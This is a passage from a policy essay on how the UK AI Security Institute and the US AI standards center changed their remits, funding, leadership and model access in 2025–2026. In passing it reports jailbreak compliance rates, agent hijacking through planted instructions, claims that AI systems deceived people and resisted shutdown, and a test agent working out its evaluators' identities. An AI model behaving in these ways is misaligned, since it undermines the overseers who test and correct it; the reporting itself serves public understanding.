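According to the institute's research agenda, the resilience team focuses on the sectors that matter most in people's lives, especially where people may encounter AI "in ways that they cannot necessarily control or consent to". That would describe someone whose benefits claim is judged by software. Yet discrimination is neither one of the team's four priorities nor among the agenda's examples of large-scale risks. The team has said it is also interested in how schools, hospitals and the justice system use AI, so it could end up studying discrimination without planning to.

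By the middle of 2026, the AI Security Institute was again using the old heading "societal impacts", now as the name of a team. Its *Research Engineer* job advert lists the team's subjects as crime, trust in information, psychological wellbeing, and the use of AI to trick or manipulate people. Its *Strategy & Delivery Adviser* advert describes the team's subject as how AI can influence "what people believe, decide, and do". The institute could evidently use the phrase under a security remit, as long as the work did not include bias.

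### What the US center tested instead

In the United States, most of the center's later work is on subjects it already covered in 2024. One example is DualChem, a chemistry test from October 2026 that the center developed with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. The two had announced their partnership in February 2025, when the center still had "safety" in its name, and the project continued through two name changes.

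FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that DualChem has 600 questions, written by experts and reviewed by people with doctoral-level knowledge. Earlier tests mostly used obviously harmful requests, but DualChem's questions are ambiguous because the same chemical process can make a useful material or a dangerous one. The center and Scale wanted to measure how much a novice could learn from a model and whether models could identify when to refuse.

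Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. They typically answered about half correctly, and the best scored roughly 67%. They did worse at assessing risk than at chemistry. Their assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from those of experts, and they usually answered even when they identified the information as potentially harmful. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

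The score is only an indirect measure of danger, since a novice with a correct answer still has to do the chemistry. Scale also sells testing services, so it has an interest in showing that more tests are needed. But the company kept the questions private so developers can't train models on them, which addresses one of the Ada Lovelace Institute's complaints about safety tests. The government chose chemistry when Scale asked which area of national security to start with.

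### Testing Chinese models for propaganda

The center's reports on Chinese models are a bigger departure. NIST published the first, about DeepSeek, on 30 September 2025. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* says that the center compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and that the American models did better on nearly all of them.

Most of the report was ordinary security testing. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The center also tested hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that divert an AI agent from its user's task. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times more likely to follow such instructions.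 The center also compared prices, which matter to buyers but have little to do with safety or security. It found that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini cost 35% less than the best DeepSeek model for the same results.

For the political part, the center gave the models a set of "politically sensitive questions" and counted the answers that repeated inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives. The DeepSeek models gave four times as many such answers as the American models. This ratio doesn't show how often DeepSeek users would get such answers. Its reliability also depends on the center's choice of questions and its judgement of what is misleading.

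The center used a similar measure in its report on Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, giving Kimi, OpenAI's GPT-5 and other models a "CCP alignment score" (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party). It is unclear whether this has become a standard part of the center's work. The list of areas evaluated in NIST's 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 includes cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, but not political content.

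The political test uses the methods of societal-harm work. Testers ask a model about politics and count the misleading answers, much as Hackenburg and colleagues did when they rated chatbots' claims. In 2023, the British government would have classed this work under damage to democracy. The public could also be harmed, because someone using an American app built on a DeepSeek model might get the Chinese government's version of events without knowing where it came from. Downloads of DeepSeek models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025.

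The center's test was security work because it targeted falsehoods that serve one foreign government. The center gave the American models the same questions, so it would have noticed if one of them had repeated Chinese propaganda. But an American model that gave voters false information about their own elections could still get an excellent score. The center also measured only what the models wrote, not whether anyone believed it, which the British researchers considered the more important question.

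The political test is therefore of little help to the present-day-harms camp. The center's staff did show that they can build a set of sensitive questions, compare models and publish the result, and they could use the same method to test for discrimination. The obstacle to doing so is political. The White House had told NIST to remove misinformation from its risk framework two months before the DeepSeek report, and the center could still count misleading answers in that report because they came from a Chinese model.

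Britain has not obviously copied this part of the American approach. The two bodies jointly assessed Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, in July 2026, and the summary on the UK institute's blog covers only the model's ability to carry out cyber-attacks.

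## How did each camp respond?

Most organisations that commented on the renamings in 2025 repeated positions they already held. In Britain, groups from the present-day-harms camp objected as soon as Kyle made his announcement in February. The catastrophic-risk camp was divided. One newsletter welcomed the change, an advocacy group said the work mattered more than the name, and a lobby group feared that the UK institute would neglect dangers from AI systems themselves.

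Critics in the present-day-harms camp might think that useful research will stop, that ministers no longer care about discrimination, or that the institute is getting too close to the armed forces and intelligence agencies. These are separate objections, and one could be right even if the others are wrong.

### Lost research

Michael Birtwistle, an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, made the fullest case that Britain was giving up useful work. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes him calling fast action on criminal misuse "laudable" and national security an essential duty of any government. But he was "deeply concerned" that the government had removed bias from the institute's scope. He said that ministers had previously promised to tackle such harms through the institute, and that it was unclear whether they still had a plan to do so.

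He cited the *International AI Safety Report* for its finding that AI systems can amplify social and political biases and lead to discrimination. Ten days later, Kyle cited the same report for its warning about risks from the models themselves. The report covers both subjects, so it doesn't settle which one a government laboratory should study.

The best reply to Birtwistle is that the institute had little research on bias to lose. Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF, a think tank that promotes new technology, made this point in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), writing that the institute's focus had "always been primarily on extreme risks". That is roughly true of the institute's work, since its last published bias tests were a year old by then. But Birtwistle was talking about what the government had promised,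 which included work on bias.

He also wanted things the old remit had not clearly offered, including attention to AI's effects on jobs and the environment, which were not among the six societal impacts in the founding paper. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. In the best-known Dutch case, tax officials used software to pick out childcare benefit claims for checking. A laboratory that tests frontier models would probably not have examined that software, whether it was called a safety institute or a security institute. These examples support the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2024 proposal for a wider institute working with regulators more than they support a return to the old institute.

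Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, called the renaming "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations in AI development". The institute had never set ethical rules for anyone, although UKTN's headline, *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards*, made this sound like a change in the rules. Dudfield was mainly worried about transparency, especially about the data companies use to train their models. If the government lost interest in that data, he said, it would leave important decisions to "the most powerful internet platforms".

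Dudfield argued that transparency and security support each other. The argument has some merit, since a tester who can't see a model's training data may miss a backdoor planted in that data. But ministers had not ruled out work on training data, and the institute had usually been unable to inspect it anyway.

Full Fact, a charity that corrects false claims, had more reason to worry about the phrase "freedom of speech". Bhatti and, in a later Fortune article, the journalist David Meyer took it to mean that the institute would no longer commit to work on disinformation. The press release didn't mention disinformation, and Full Fact could easily have read the phrase the same way. However, the institute's persuasion experiments were already under way and continued.

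### Lost recognition

Ministers can upset people by dropping a subject from an institute's remit, even if its scientists barely study it. While bias was in the remit, a campaigner who thought a chatbot discriminated could ask the institute why it had not tested for this. After February 2025, officials could answer that testing for bias was not the institute's job.

The institute also edited its website. According to Politico, quoted in Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*, it replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" among its reasons for evaluating models, and removed references to AI creating "unequal outcomes" and "harming individual welfare". It also replaced "public accountability" with keeping the public "safe and secure". This last edit may matter most to campaigners, because it removes the implication that the public can demand answers.

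*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, argues that the new remit reduced "contestatory access for affected publics", meaning that people affected by AI have less opportunity to challenge its use and governance. It also counts two changes to the institute's mandate in 15 months.

That probably overstates what people lost. The institute never ruled on anyone's complaint, and the public reporting channel in its founding paper was only a suggestion. Campaigners had been able to ask for its attention but were never guaranteed it. Still, Birtwistle was right that the government was signalling something about its priorities. A spokesperson for Kyle's department told UKTN that bias and free speech had "never been priorities for the Institute", but that the government remained committed to tackling bias by supporting "market innovation and regulators".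 That would not reassure people who had believed the government in 2023, though it might satisfy those who only wanted the research done somewhere.

In the United States, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) of Harvard complained in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* that the administration had ignored civil society. They had analysed 10,068 public comments on the planned AI Action Plan. Almost 94% of respondents from civil society focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety, while 41% of submissions from large technology companies favoured putting speed and innovation first. The comments were about a national plan, not the US center, and people who answer government consultations are rarely typical of the public. But the comments do show that officials had heard from civil society before Lutnick published his list of duties.

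American groups had less to object to in that list than British groups had in Kyle's announcement, because Lutnick had left out bias without saying so. Their bigger worry in early 2025 was that the center might close. Reports in February suggested that the administration would dismiss as many as 500 NIST staff. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, responded that closing the center would not make American companies more competitive (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*). She called its role "basic, commonsense" and did not mention civil rights.

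### Closeness to the security state

AI Now had a different objection. In its statement on the British renaming, Khlaaf, the group's chief AI scientist, wrote about the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and didn't mention bias. AI companies had begun to offer frontier models for defence and intelligence work, and she warned that these models were vulnerable to cyber-attack and that an adversary might be able to extract sensitive data from them.

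She welcomed signs that the institute might investigate, but feared it would do so superficially and give the systems "a clean chit before they are ready". She wanted independent evaluations, "insulated from industry partnerships", like those engineers carry out on other systems whose failure could kill people. She thought a weak test could have the effect of promoting military AI, though she did not accuse the institute of promoting it.

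Two months later, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) set out the reasoning behind this in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Safety engineers ask how much risk a society will accept, then check a design against that limit. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped develop the method for nuclear power. He suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, close to the risks people accept in everyday life. Starr believed that in a democracy technical experts should measure a risk but not decide how much of it the public must bear.

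Governments have not agreed on any such limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have filled the gap with limits of their own, and have used talk of an arms race and human extinction to justify the military use of unreliable systems. They also accuse these organisations of borrowing engineering terms, such as "safety case" (a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use), for looser practices. They think lax testing of military AI could eventually make civilian infrastructure less safe, because military and civilian standards influence each other.

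AI Now objected both to the turn toward "security" and to how AI researchers used "safety". The UK institute had set up a Safety Case Team in 2024, before Kyle renamed it, so restoring the old name would not have satisfied Khlaaf.

A defender of the institute could reply that it can't formally clear anyone's model, since its founding paper said it would not declare any system safe. The armed forces may buy AI whether or not the institute tests it, and some outside testing is better than none. But a company can still advertise that a government laboratory tested its model, and a buyer may not ask what the tests covered. Khlaaf's demand for independence is hard to meet while the institute relies on the companies for access to unreleased models.

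### The catastrophic-risk camp

Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI policy, welcomed the change most warmly. Its writer saw it as "a refocus on catastrophic and existential risks", though others had said Britain was turning away from catastrophic risk. He described the new name mainly as an attempt to please Trump, but thought it sensible. He believed that packaging ethics with safety had made progress on safety harder, because Republicans would reject the whole package over the part they disliked. He called bias "very important" but "politically intractable in the near future".

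This is a reasonable political judgement, and Kyle's decision to drop bias while keeping loss of control fits it well. The American case fits less well, because Lutnick's list of duties omitted both discrimination and tests of AI that acts on its own. Dropping the subject Republicans disliked did not keep those tests on the list, and some Republicans disliked both subjects. The same issue of the newsletter quotes Vice President Vance dismissing AI's risks as either "overstated" or "difficult to avoid".

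The Center for AI Policy, an American lobby group, was much less pleased. It did not object to the name and told American officials they could copy it. But in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), it was worried because every danger on the British list had a human culprit. It compared this to checking who is flying an aeroplane but not whether the aeroplane works. It said AI systems had already deceived people strategically and resisted being shut down, and that they might malfunction while running a water supply, a power grid or a financial market.

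Ian Hogarth, the UK institute's chair, replied that it was "not just bad actors" who might threaten security, according to Transformer. He said the institute still took seriously the problem of controlling systems like artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. Kyle said much the same in Munich. The lobby group had apparently judged the change by the press release announcing it, which left out loss of control, and was too pessimistic about Britain.

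It was more accurate about its own country. It had asked that the US center keep studying the "technical risks inherent in the AI systems" as well as misuse. When Lutnick published his list in June, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that loss of control was missing, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. The same issue reported that the Center for AI Policy had shut down for lack of money.

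*Position* (2026), a paper on what tests of AI behaviour can prove, makes a broader version of this complaint. It groups the two renamings with the changing titles of the international AI summits, from "Safety" in 2023 to "Action" in 2025 and "Impact" in 2026. It argues that although each change had its own cause, together they moved public attention away from checking for catastrophic risks before release. This argument is about how governments describe their work, which can differ from the work itself, as the UK institute's continued research on loss of control shows.

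Americans for Responsible Innovation, which works on both kinds of harm, reacted most calmly to the renamings. Its president, Brad Carson, said of the British institute that "the title above the door may change" but the work had to go on, and that security and safety "go hand in hand" (MacKenzie, *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*). In June, he likewise presented the US center's new name as a continuation of its core mission and a sign of bipartisan support.

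Some evidence supported Carson's claim about bipartisanship. In late 2024, before Trump returned to office, Republican congressman Jay Obernolte introduced a bill to rename the center the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. At least one Republican therefore already wanted to keep the center but drop "safety" from its name. Carson was right that the tests for hacking and weapons continued, but he did not mention the duties that Lutnick had left out.

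His organisation also described NIST's work in terms that would appeal to the new administration. According to MacKenzie, it said that NIST's work on evaluating frontier AI "began under the first Trump Administration". NIST did publish a plan for AI standards in 2019, but the center that tests frontier models dates from 2023. A Republican official would presumably find it easier to defend something Trump had started. Carson ended by asking lawmakers to give the center enough "resources and authority", which suggests he did not think the new name had secured its future.

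None of these groups said they feared losing civil rights organisations as allies. The Center for AI Policy wrote that the merit of preventing bias "can be debated", which is an unusual thing to say about an ally's main concern.

### Companies and trade bodies

Companies and their associations mostly welcomed the changes. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, said in *BSA Welcomes Creation of Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) that the US center could bring "clarity and consistency" to AI testing. It particularly liked having one main contact in government. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in the UK government's press release that the company would keep working closely with the UK institute.

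OpenAI had asked for something similar in March. It wanted the administration to turn the center into a "single, efficient 'front door'" to the federal government, which would also spare companies a patchwork of state laws. Carvão and colleagues describe this as choosing speed over scrutiny. Their criticism is fair when it comes to the state laws, but the front door was not a new idea, because Biden had already made the center the government's main point of contact for testing.

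On 10 March, while the administration was considering cuts to NIST, eight organisations sent Lutnick a letter, *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025). Most were trade or technology industry groups, but Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Policy also signed. They said they recognised "the need to shift priorities toward a security-focused approach", and warned that shrinking NIST would damage American leadership in AI. They mentioned neither discrimination nor loss of control. They also praised NIST's risk framework as "light-touch", four months before the White House told NIST to remove parts of it.

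The Center for Data Innovation also signed that letter, although it had scorned the British renaming. Bhatti thought "safety" and "security" were both the wrong emphasis, and that Britain should have created an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using AI. According to ITIF, she said the new name only drew attention to the institute's "limited relevance". The two positions are compatible, because the letter defended NIST mainly for its standards and its help to industry.

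Industry's approval is weak evidence that either remit was right, because companies have every reason to like a tester with no power over them.

### Who changed position

| Organisation | Before 2025 | In 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Wanted a wider remit and legal powers for the UK institute | Objected to the narrower remit | None |
| AI Now | Warned against the power of AI companies | Warned against weak tests of military AI and ties to industry | New focus, same distrust |
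| Center for Democracy & Technology | Asked the US center to cover existing harms | Defended the center against cuts | Same support, different argument |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Campaigned to make the center permanent | Called its new form a continuation | None |
| Center for AI Policy | Warned that officials could shift the center's scope | Opposed a focus on misuse alone, then signed the March letter | Softened |
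| Software & Information Industry Association | Praised the center's work on AI safety | Signed the March letter | New emphasis |
| Business Software Alliance | Supported making the center permanent | Welcomed its new form | None |

The Center for AI Policy's public position changed the most, in less than a month. In February it wanted the center to study faults in AI systems as well as misuse. In March it signed a letter that accepted a "security-focused approach" and didn't ask for research on faults. It may not have changed its mind, since organisations often sign joint letters that omit something they care about, especially when the alternative might be no center at all.

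The Software & Information Industry Association changed its language to suit the government. Under Biden, Lekas, one of its senior vice presidents, had praised the center as a cornerstone of "the science of AI safety" that would reflect the interests of civil society. The March letter, which the association also signed, was about security and growth. The Business Software Alliance had less to change, because the October 2024 letter it had signed, from Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Information Technology Industry Council, already made a similar case.

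### What only a government can do

A small public laboratory has good reason to concentrate on work that nobody else can do. Weapons tests, which require secret knowledge, are one example. Testing whether models will produce images of child sexual abuse is an even clearer one. Possessing such images is a crime in Britain, so a university can't simply ask a model for some and count how often it complies. It can, however, test a chatbot's careers advice by using fictional teenagers.

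Other public bodies were also already dealing with bias. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, describes how Parliament was worrying about biased AI in 2016. In 2018 a House of Lords committee dismissed many of the hopes and fears about AI as "out of kilter with reality", and the government set up a centre for data ethics. By 2022 ministers were telling existing regulators to deal with AI wherever people used it. Nobody had a similar responsibility for the most advanced models, and ministers created the UK institute after ChatGPT made that gap look dangerous. On this account, the government needed the institute to deal with the most advanced models, and bias was a late addition to its work.

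Ritchie and colleagues would divide the work in a similar way. They want a new regulator for the development of the most advanced AI and updated discrimination law. This would answer much of Birtwistle's complaint, since somebody would be responsible for each kind of harm. An institute can reasonably leave bias to others only if they deal with it. But when Ritchie and colleagues published their proposals in July 2025, the government had not yet passed the frontier AI law it had promised.

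Regulators and universities also lack the institute's access to models before release. If a new model gives worse advice to poorer teenagers, outsiders will probably find out only once teenagers are using it. A few bias tests would have taken the institute little extra work while it already had the model, and would have produced evidence that nobody else could provide.

The institute also does some work that doesn't need a government. It ran its persuasion experiments with paid volunteers, and an ordinary survey company could have asked its questions about emotional reliance. Geoffrey Irving, its departing chief scientist, defends this kind of work in *Reflections on AISI*. He writes that the institute's research is sometimes good because it happens inside government, and sometimes because the institute is "an independent research org full of talented people". He once thought most technical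 safety research belonged inside AI companies, but later called that "a bad take". His argument for independent research also applies to research on bias, although he doesn't make that connection.

### Can security and societal harm be separated?

Critics of the narrow remit can also argue that the boundary between safety and security is artificial. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) proposes that "security" should mean defending against malicious people and protecting AI systems from deliberate attack, but it concedes that misuse is hard to classify. If someone uses an image generator to make pictures of child abuse, this looks like a security problem because the user is a criminal. But the generator may also be a defective product, because the developer trained it on the wrong pictures or gave it weak safeguards.

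Fraud and manipulation raise the same difficulty. Cloning a daughter's voice to steal from her father is a crime, but whether the scam works depends on how readily people trust what they hear. Researchers studying persuasive chatbots learn about both foreign propaganda and ordinary advertising from the same experiment.

A division of labour can work even when the boundaries are blurred. Police officers and social workers both deal with violent homes, but they have different jobs. Kyle's harder problem was explaining why he left out bias while keeping or adding other subjects. The table compares three possible reasons for including a subject.

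| Subject | Needs secrets or legal protection | Someone intends the harm | Could kill many people at once | Position in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Loss of control | Mostly not | No | Yes | Kept |
| Child sexual abuse images | Yes | Yes | No | Added |
| Fraud | No | Yes | No | Added |
| Emotional reliance on chatbots | No | Usually not | No | Not mentioned |
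| Bias | No | Usually not | No | Dropped |

No single reason explains the remit. Limiting it to deliberate harm would exclude loss of control, and limiting it to mass deaths would exclude fraud. But every subject that ministers kept or added meets at least one of the three tests, and bias meets none. The narrow remit is therefore more coherent than its critics allow, although ministers never defended it in these terms and the institute's work on emotional reliance doesn't fit.

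The column on mass deaths also favours one way of counting harm. Starr, the nuclear engineer, distinguished the danger of a single event that kills many people from the danger each person faces in an ordinary year. Khlaaf and Myers West report his view that democracies consider both, while military organisations give too much weight to the first. A model that gave slightly worse careers advice to millions of poorer teenagers would never count as a catastrophe, however large their combined loss.

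## Did the narrower remit protect the institutes?

One argument for the narrower remits was that an institute would be safer if it avoided subjects that politicians fight over. The newsletter Transformer made a version of this argument in 2025. If it was right, the institutes should have gained something after they stopped working on bias, such as more money, better access to new models or some protection from politicians.

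The two institutes have fared very differently. By early December 2026, the British prime minister was quoting the UK institute's warnings to Parliament. The US center had no permanent director and the same small budget as in 2024, and the administration had reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on leading models. Neither remit still covered bias, so its removal can't explain the difference.

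| Measure | US center | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | About $10 million a year, as in 2024 | About eight times as much, and probably rising |
| Leadership | Lost two directors in 2026; has an acting one | Some senior departures; two directors in post |
| Access to new models | Agreements with five developers, up from two | Good, with interruptions in 2026 |
| Freedom to publish | Still issues guidance, but reportedly not reports on leading models | Publishes tests of named American models |
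| Basis in law | None; a bill passed a House committee | None |

### Money

Congress gave the US center up to $10 million for 2026, the same as in 2024 under Biden, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The center kept its funding after the change of president but didn't get more for its added work. Lutnick had given it new responsibilities concerning foreign AI, and in May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to those with OpenAI and Anthropic.

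The US center's budget is about one-eighth of the UK institute's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November. That implies roughly $80 million a year for the UK institute. News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts its government funding at £360 million, which must cover several years.

The UK institute's new remit had little to do with its basic funding. Ministers promised steady funding in 2023, when its remit still included bias.

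The new remit more plausibly helped bring in the money that came later. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This came on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The government has not said how much the institute will get. But a finance ministry can put a security institute in the same budget line as cyber defence more easily than it could a body known for testing careers advice. However, the Budget came almost two years after the renaming, in a year when AI incidents had alarmed ministers, who might have paid for more testing whatever the institute was called.

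### Directors and staff

The US center lost two directors within about three months. Collin Burns took over in April 2026, and the White House pushed him out four days later because of his ties to Anthropic, which had clashed with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) collects the press reports of both departures. The Commerce Department gave no reason for Fall's resignation, but according to one of those reports, his appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman has since run the center while also directing NIST.

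Burns's removal is the clearest case of political interference with the center. It had nothing to do with bias, so the narrower remit could not have protected him. Only a few companies build frontier models, so many people qualified to test them will have worked for or alongside one of those companies. If the White House treats such ties as disqualifying when it dislikes the company, the center will have trouble finding a director whatever its duties are.

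Britain has also lost senior people, but in a more orderly way. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons. She stayed on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, is leaving too. Losing both in the same year would hurt any laboratory, although *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with bringing top technical talent into government for less than companies pay.

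Ties to Anthropic have been much less of a handicap in London. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying job with the company in 2026 and planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, told the AI minister in a letter that this was "a clear conflict of interest" (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). ARIA is separate from the institute, so her complaint was not a criticism of the institute's staff. But it suggests that in Britain the risk to public bodies comes more from closeness to the companies than from hostility to them.

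### What the US center can publish

In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told the center to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, attributes the story to several people familiar with the matter. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. In November the Associated Press wrote more broadly that the center "has stopped publishing its research".

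That claim is too broad. In early December NIST listed two recent documents from the center: its draft on measuring uplift and a guide to preparing for incidents while training and testing AI. The joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 dates from July, a month after the reported order, and Scale published the DualChem results in October.

The center still publishes guidance on how to test, and at least one assessment of a Chinese model has come out since June. But it seems to have stopped its own reporting on the leading American models. This is a serious loss, because a guide to measuring uplift helps other testers but doesn't show whether a particular new model would help a novice make a weapon.

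Keeping such results secret can be justified, because a report showing which model is best at breaking into networks would interest criminals as well as officials. The UK's AI Security Institute also withholds some information, saying its work is too sensitive for it to publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives.

But Britain has shown that a security body can publish a good deal. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in global networks. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for testing. Six days after the announcement, the institute published its findings, including a significant improvement in simulated multi-step cyber-attacks. The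 American order seems to cover this kind of result.

The AI Security Institute also published an embarrassing result about itself that month. Staff had put an AI agent in a sealed test environment and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent worked out the institute's name, inferred the identity of one of the people running the test, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

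### Reporting to the White House

The center is part of the Commerce Department, but two former government officials told the Associated Press that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The two asked for anonymity to protect people still working there. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center.

Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Both could be right. Nobody has produced evidence that officials changed a result, but if the center no longer publishes results on leading models, outsiders have little chance of noticing a change.

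Other documents have also been hard to get. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents on its voluntary testing scheme. In September, it had reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for the documents. The refusal came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director.

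Becoming a security body may have made the center easier to push aside. Many other parts of the American government work on cybersecurity, some of them much closer to the president, while few compete to write measurement standards. When the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, it didn't name the center among the agencies involved. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported in July that the administration was using Gold Eagle to decide which organisations could use the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed that.

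### Access to new models

Both institutes kept their access to unreleased models after the renamings. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that in October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both described voluntary work with the two institutes. The UK institute had written a few weeks earlier about developers giving testers deep access to their systems.

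In the United States, the agreements of May 2026 then widened access. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. The center has done best on access, which is consistent with the argument for a narrow remit but would also be expected from a government newly worried about hacking.

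Britain's access turned out to depend on Washington as well as on the companies.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | UK institute tests Mythos and publishes its findings |
| June | US Commerce Department orders Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models |
| By July | US government changes course on Mythos |
| September | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the UK institute |
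| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House has asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the institute |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the administration has dropped the request |
| 12 October | British government says the institute is testing the latest models |

In June Keir Starmer, then prime minister, spent a weekend lobbying for an exemption from the Commerce Department's order. Washington replied that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The order covered all foreign access, so it presumably applied to the UK institute too.

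The September request, from the Office of the National Cyber Director, was aimed at the institute itself. The office wanted American officials to test each new model first and make sure that American systems were secure. A senior official explained why to Politico: "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5.1 for American organisations only, and said it was working with the government to reach partners abroad as quickly as possible. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts this as the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model to the institute.

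Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The real gap was probably longer, because Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 before the first report. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, treated the reversal as a sign that the administration was softening towards international safety work. Neither government has published terms that would prevent another request.

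Britain had already narrowed the institute's remit, but the US government still put its own testers first. No American official is known to have complained about the remit during the dispute, and the explanation an official gave would have applied equally to an institute that studied only bioweapons.

### Britain's October measures and the November letter

The day after the Telegraph's report, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced security measures. The government said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that it would expand the use of frontier AI in its own cyber defence, after two pilots had helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses. It would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human oversight. It would also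 look at how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses. The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre would work out how to respond to an incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

These measures gave the institute a bigger role in government, and most of them depend on the subject of loss of control, which Kyle had kept. The institute's most prominent intervention so far also depended on that subject. On 29 November, its directors set out their concerns about the pace of AI development in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham, who had replaced Starmer in July, read out parts of the letter the next day to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister.

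The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far the process would go. They also believed, with high uncertainty, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quotes them as saying that current safety techniques had "significant limitations". They saw no reliable evidence that these would be adequate for much more capable systems.

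Burnham made the warning stronger. The same article attributes to the letter a claim that AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows that those words were Burnham's own comment on a passage in which the directors stressed how little they knew. He also called the situation a "dangerous tipping point". Government scientists often face this difficulty because they can't control what a politician adds to their words.

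Burnham, the Labour prime minister, announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and said he would seek an agreement on AI when Britain led the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The institute was to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Burnham also praised his Conservative predecessor Rishi Sunak for founding the institute, which he called "a global asset". It has now worked under three prime ministers from two parties, and few public bodies of its age have that much political support.

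The letter is better evidence of the directors' influence than of their independence, because their warning supported a campaign Burnham was already planning. He had said in September that he would put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. It would be a harder test of the directors' independence if they wanted to publish a finding that, for instance, an AI system the government relied on was unsafe.

### Legal basis

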